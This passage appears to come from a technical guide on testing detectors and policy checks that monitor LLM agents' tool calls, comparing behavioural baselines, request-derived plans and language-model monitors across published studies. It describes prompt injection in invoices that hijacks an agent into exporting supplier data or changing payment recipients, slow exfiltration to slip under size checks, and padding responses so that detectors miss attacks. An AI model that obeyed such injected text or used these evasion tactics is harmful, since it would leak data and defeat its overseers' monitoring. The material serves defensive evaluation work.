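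An attacker could use this weakness. The supplier table has 18,000 rows and the invoice agent usually reads one at a time, so a full export would return far more rows than usual. A thief who fetched ten rows at a time would need 1,800 calls, or nine days of the agent's normal activity. The result-size check would probably miss these calls, but a check on the number of calls might catch them. The team should plant both slow and fast versions of an attack.

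The 100% for unseen tools deserves some suspicion, because a detector can easily flag every new tool when harmless runs rarely contain one. The invented company has 50 harmless first uses of a tool a day and a budget of ten false alerts, so its detector couldn't flag them all. Anomalies need to be planted among runs that contain a realistic amount of harmless new behaviour.

Perfect detection can also mean that the attacks were too easy, as with *agentnorm*'s generated attacks. The library's developers call even the planted-anomaly results an upper bound, because a real attacker can adapt and because they planted only anomalies that somebody had thought of.

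Planting more runs also makes the result more precise. With 2,400 runs, the 95% interval for the tenfold result is 4.0% to 5.8%. If a team plants 30 exports and catches all 30, the true detection rate could still be as low as 88%. Planting the same anomaly every day for two weeks is also worthwhile. If its scores fall, the baseline is learning to treat the attack as normal.

### Holding out agents and tools

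To imitate a newcomer, the team can delete an agent's history, including its contribution to the peer group, and replay its first ten days. Doing this for one of the 40 invoice agents tests how well the baseline works when it relies on data from close peers. If the team deletes the histories of all 40, it can test how the baseline handles a job that is new to the company. The team can also imitate a new tool by deleting every past call to it.

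Abbasi and colleagues measured how unfamiliar tools affect detectors, using AgentDrift, a public collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. Their detectors learned from labelled attacks, which baselines don't, so the results don't carry over directly to baselines. One detector used ten behavioural measures that didn't depend on tool names, such as run and response length. Another added a count of the calls to each tool, and a third read the sequence of tools. They set each detector's threshold on the training data, then hid tool names in the test data to simulate new tools.

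| What the detector used | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | Harmless runs flagged, all tools known | Harmless runs flagged, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detector that used tool counts performed best when the tools were familiar and worst when they were unfamiliar. Its lead over the detector that ignored tool counts disappeared when about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, and was already gone at 48%.

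This happened because the sequence detector represented every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder, but its training data contained no unfamiliar tools, so it was never trained on the placeholder. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced 20% of the tool names with the placeholder during training, the AUC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794. The share of harmless runs flagged stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were new, and accuracy on known tools didn't fall. A baseline can fail in a similar way if it treats every tool without a history as suspicious, as *agentnorm* did when it flagged every harmless run by an agent that was new to it.

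Half the company's tools would rarely be new at once, except after a move to a different accounting system. The result matters more to a company that buys a detector trained elsewhere. Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat agents. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift. All of these detectors had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

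Thresholds also failed to carry over to new areas of work, even when the rankings did. One detector converted the text of each step into numbers, so unfamiliar tool names caused no special difficulty. In the original test it flagged 0.1% of harmless runs. When the researchers held out a whole area of work, that rate rose to between 5% and 11% in three areas, while in the other two the detector caught only 35% and 62% of attacks. A company that buys a detector therefore needs to reset the threshold and retest the detector on its own runs.

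### Reporting results at a realistic prevalence

In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six didn't test on a second benchmark or data source. The share of attacks greatly affects how many of a detector's alerts are real. The detector with tool counts caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless runs. If half the runs were attacks, about 80% of its alerts would be real. If 2% were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, or about 12 false alerts for each real one.

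Two other systems look better, but the mix of cases in their tests hides a similar problem. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns rules from harmless runs. It works out the usual order of tool use, splits each run into short units, and has a language model summarise the conditions in which each unit occurs. The system might learn, for example, that an agent refers patients with knee pain to orthopaedics.

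The researchers tested TraceAegis on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that handles purchase requests, using 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path. The rest followed a familiar path with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the hospital agent's abnormal runs with a precision of 96.7%. The same model without the learned rules caught 77.7%.

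This is useful evidence that a learned baseline can cover the content of calls as well as their order, but the result depends on the language model. With the weakest model, TraceAegis caught all 150 of the purchasing agent's unfamiliar paths but only 64 of the 150 familiar paths with the wrong content. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order or content of a run, but Liu and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for that exercise.

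*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* makes a stronger case for recording content. On tasks absent from training, its best detector, which used the text of arguments and responses, had an AUC of 0.975. The detector that used only tool names, argument hashes and response lengths had an AUC of 0.640. Most of the attacks changed what the calls contained, not which tools the agent used. But the data had 3,797 attacked sessions and only 605 harmless ones, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right 86% of the time.

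The table converts the three results to a lower prevalence. The last column assumes the company's 5,000 runs a day, two of them malicious.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision in its own test mix | Precision at 2% | False alerts a day at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and tool counts | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% | 960 |
| TraceAegis, hospital agent | 96.3% | 3.3% | 97% | 37% | 164 |
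| Text of arguments and responses | 92.7% | 7.1% | 99% | 21% | 355 |

None of them gets false alerts down to anywhere near ten a day. A stricter threshold would reduce the number, but the detector could then miss most of what it now catches. For example, *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) studied detectors of hidden traffic between malware and its operators, on data in which 55.1% of connections were malicious. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.88, but flagging every connection would have scored 0.71. With false positives limited to 1%, one version found 13.2% of the malicious connections and another found none.

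Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues' detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A team should therefore include hard negatives, such as the auditors' export, in its tests about as often as they occur in practice. Canale added 40 to 55 harmless look-alikes to each simulated run, nearly as many as the attacks.

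An average can also hide how a detector performs on new agents. *agentnorm* catches 98.7% of runs with three extra calls when the agent is established, but none when the agent is new. At a company where one agent in five is new, the average would be 79%, which looks acceptable. False alerts also need to be reported separately for new and established agents. If new agents make 1,000 of the company's 5,000 daily runs and account for eight of its ten false alerts, the company is within its budget, but a new agent's run is 16 times as likely to raise a false alert as an established agent's.

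### Checking what the detector has learned

A detector can do well in a test by recognising signs of how the data was made. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appear in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless ones. A simple word-based detector trained on some AgentDojo tasks had an AUC of 0.996 on others, but it could have achieved this by recognising those phrases. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary runs and only 5% of attacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues recommend including a simple word-based detector in every test. If it does nearly as well as the system under test, the data may be too easy.

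The study of content features may have a related problem. In its main dataset, the harmless sessions came from eight language models but all the attacks targeted one model, so a detector that reads text could partly learn that model's style. *Skynet* (2026) sensibly sets its threshold at a high percentile of harmless workflows' scores, chosen to fit a false-positive budget. But according to Abbasi and colleagues, its harmless and anomalous test runs came partly from different sources, so recognising the source could have improved its results.

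Attackers can control some of the cues a detector uses. In AgentDrift, the responses that agents received tended to be shorter in attacked runs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the response that contained the malicious instructions, the detector with tool counts caught 3.3% of attacks, down from 77.1%, and the sequence detector caught none. They didn't check whether the padded response would still have fooled an agent, but padding a web page or an invoice is easy. A team can test its own baseline in the same way by changing one recorded field at a time.

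### Comparing a baseline with a check on the request

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested personal baselines against an explicit policy. To create the policy, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools before the agent starts. It then writes a plan listing the tools the task needs and, where the request determines them, the acceptable arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the plan. Instructions hidden in an email can't add to the plan, because the model writes it before the agent opens any email.

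For the baselines, Shavit built 12 simulated principals from 40 of AgentDojo's office tasks. Each principal had its own mix of email, calendar, file and other work, and its own speed. Each session had 20 to 30 tasks and about 51 calls. Each principal had 24 harmless sessions for fitting, eight for validation and 20 for testing. It also had 20 test sessions for each of three attacks. In the first attack, another person took over partway through the session. In the second, the principal's behaviour gradually shifted towards somebody else's. In the third, prompt injection hijacked one or two tasks in an otherwise normal session.

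The baselines summarised the last 20 calls by how often each tool appeared, how varied its arguments were and how the calls were spaced in time. One baseline compared these figures with the current session so far, and another with the principal's earlier sessions. The table shows the share of attack calls caught at a false-positive rate of 5%, where random guessing would also catch 5%.

| Detector | Takeover by another person | Gradual shift | Hijacked calls |
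|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the request | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Baseline from the current session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Baseline from earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Baseline from earlier sessions, with the request check's scores added | 19.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |

The request check was far better than the baseline from earlier sessions at detecting hijacked calls. It was useless against a takeover, because the intruder's requests produce a new plan that permits whatever the intruder wants. The baseline did better against takeovers but still missed three quarters of the calls.

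The test probably understates how well baselines can detect hijacking. A score over 20 calls dilutes one or two bad ones, much as the uniqueness method diluted the supplier export. The baselines also measured how varied the arguments were, not whether a particular recipient was new. A baseline that scored single calls and kept a record of past recipients might have caught more, but the experiment didn't test one. Shavit acknowledges that richer behavioural data might help. When sessions lasted only about 20 calls, the baseline from the current session performed close to chance, because it gave no score until the 20th call.

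Both methods produce far too many false alarms at the setting in the table. With the company's 200,000 calls a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alerts a day, a thousand times its budget. The result therefore shows which method ranked the calls better, but not what either would catch within a realistic budget.

### Learned baselines or explicit policies

There are reasons to use policies besides the 76%. A policy works on an agent's first day, and repeated attacks don't gradually make it more permissive. It can also be very simple. One of AgentDojo's built-in defences has a language model choose, before the task begins, which tools the agent may use. On the tasks Shavit used for testing, this cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of its attack-free tasks, compared with 67.1% without the defence. The check in *agentnorm* that caught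 every run with another customer's data is also a policy. For an agent with one narrow job, such as the invoice agent, somebody can write the list of allowed tools once and correct it when it turns out to be wrong.

Policies do badly when tasks vary. Shavit's full plan, which also enforced the order of the steps, cut successful attacks to 3.3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version that ignored the order and let the agent read its user's data freely still flagged 25%, which would be about 1,270 of the company's runs a day. In a single trial, having a second language model review the flagged calls reduced the share from 28% to 21%. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool the plan had left out.

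AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, instead uses a language model to check after each action whether the action serves the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues found that it ranked AgentDojo's runs well, with an AUC of 0.93, without being trained on that benchmark. But when attacks are rare, most of its alerts are still false. At an attack prevalence of 2%, its precision was only 9.6% with Llama 3.3, an open model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

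Supporters of baselines can also point out how much a policy permits. In 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans, the request didn't determine any arguments, so the check accepted any value. Liu and colleagues argue that trying to write complete rules takes a lot of work and still leaves gaps, whereas TraceAegis learns its rules from ordinary runs. A baseline can also flag a strange request from an authorised person, which a check against the request, by design, can't do.

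The supplier export shows how the two differ. Suppose the clerk normally asks the invoice agent to clear the day's invoices.

| What happens | Check against the request | Agent's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice triggers an export | Flags it | Flags it |
| The clerk asks for an export for the auditors | Allows it | Flags it, a false alarm |
| A thief with the clerk's login asks for an export | Allows it | Flags it |
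| Hidden text changes the recipient of a payment | Allows it if the request names no recipient | Flags it if the log records recipients and this one is new |
| A foreign invoice needs the currency tool, which the plan omits but the agent uses daily | Flags it, a false alarm | Allows it |

The fourth case is probably the hardest. In the study of content features, one detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's inputs and its responses, but only 37% of those that changed the inputs alone. New suppliers also need to be paid, so flagging every new recipient would catch many honest ones.

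The evidence favours policies for hijacked agents and baselines for stolen accounts, but much of it comes from simulations and old logs. Shavit replayed runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o, in which nearly half of the attacks succeeded. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the malicious instructions in none of 20 runs, so a defence had nothing to prevent. Neither Shavit nor Abbasi and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it, and only one of the eleven evaluations in the audit did.

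Some systems use both approaches. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first compares each proposed action with patterns from recorded runs and marks it as allowed, blocked or unclear. It then allows unclear actions whose arguments are on an approved list and come from trusted sources. A language model compares the remaining unclear actions with what the user asked for. The paper warns that very strict limits would take away the flexibility that makes agents useful.

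The way a company combines the two methods also needs testing. When Shavit fed the request check's scores into the baseline from earlier sessions, detection of takeovers fell from 24.2% to 19.5%, because those scores contained no information about who was making the requests. It seems safer to keep the two detectors separate and combine their alerts afterwards. The company can then plant each of the five cases above and record which detector raises an alert.
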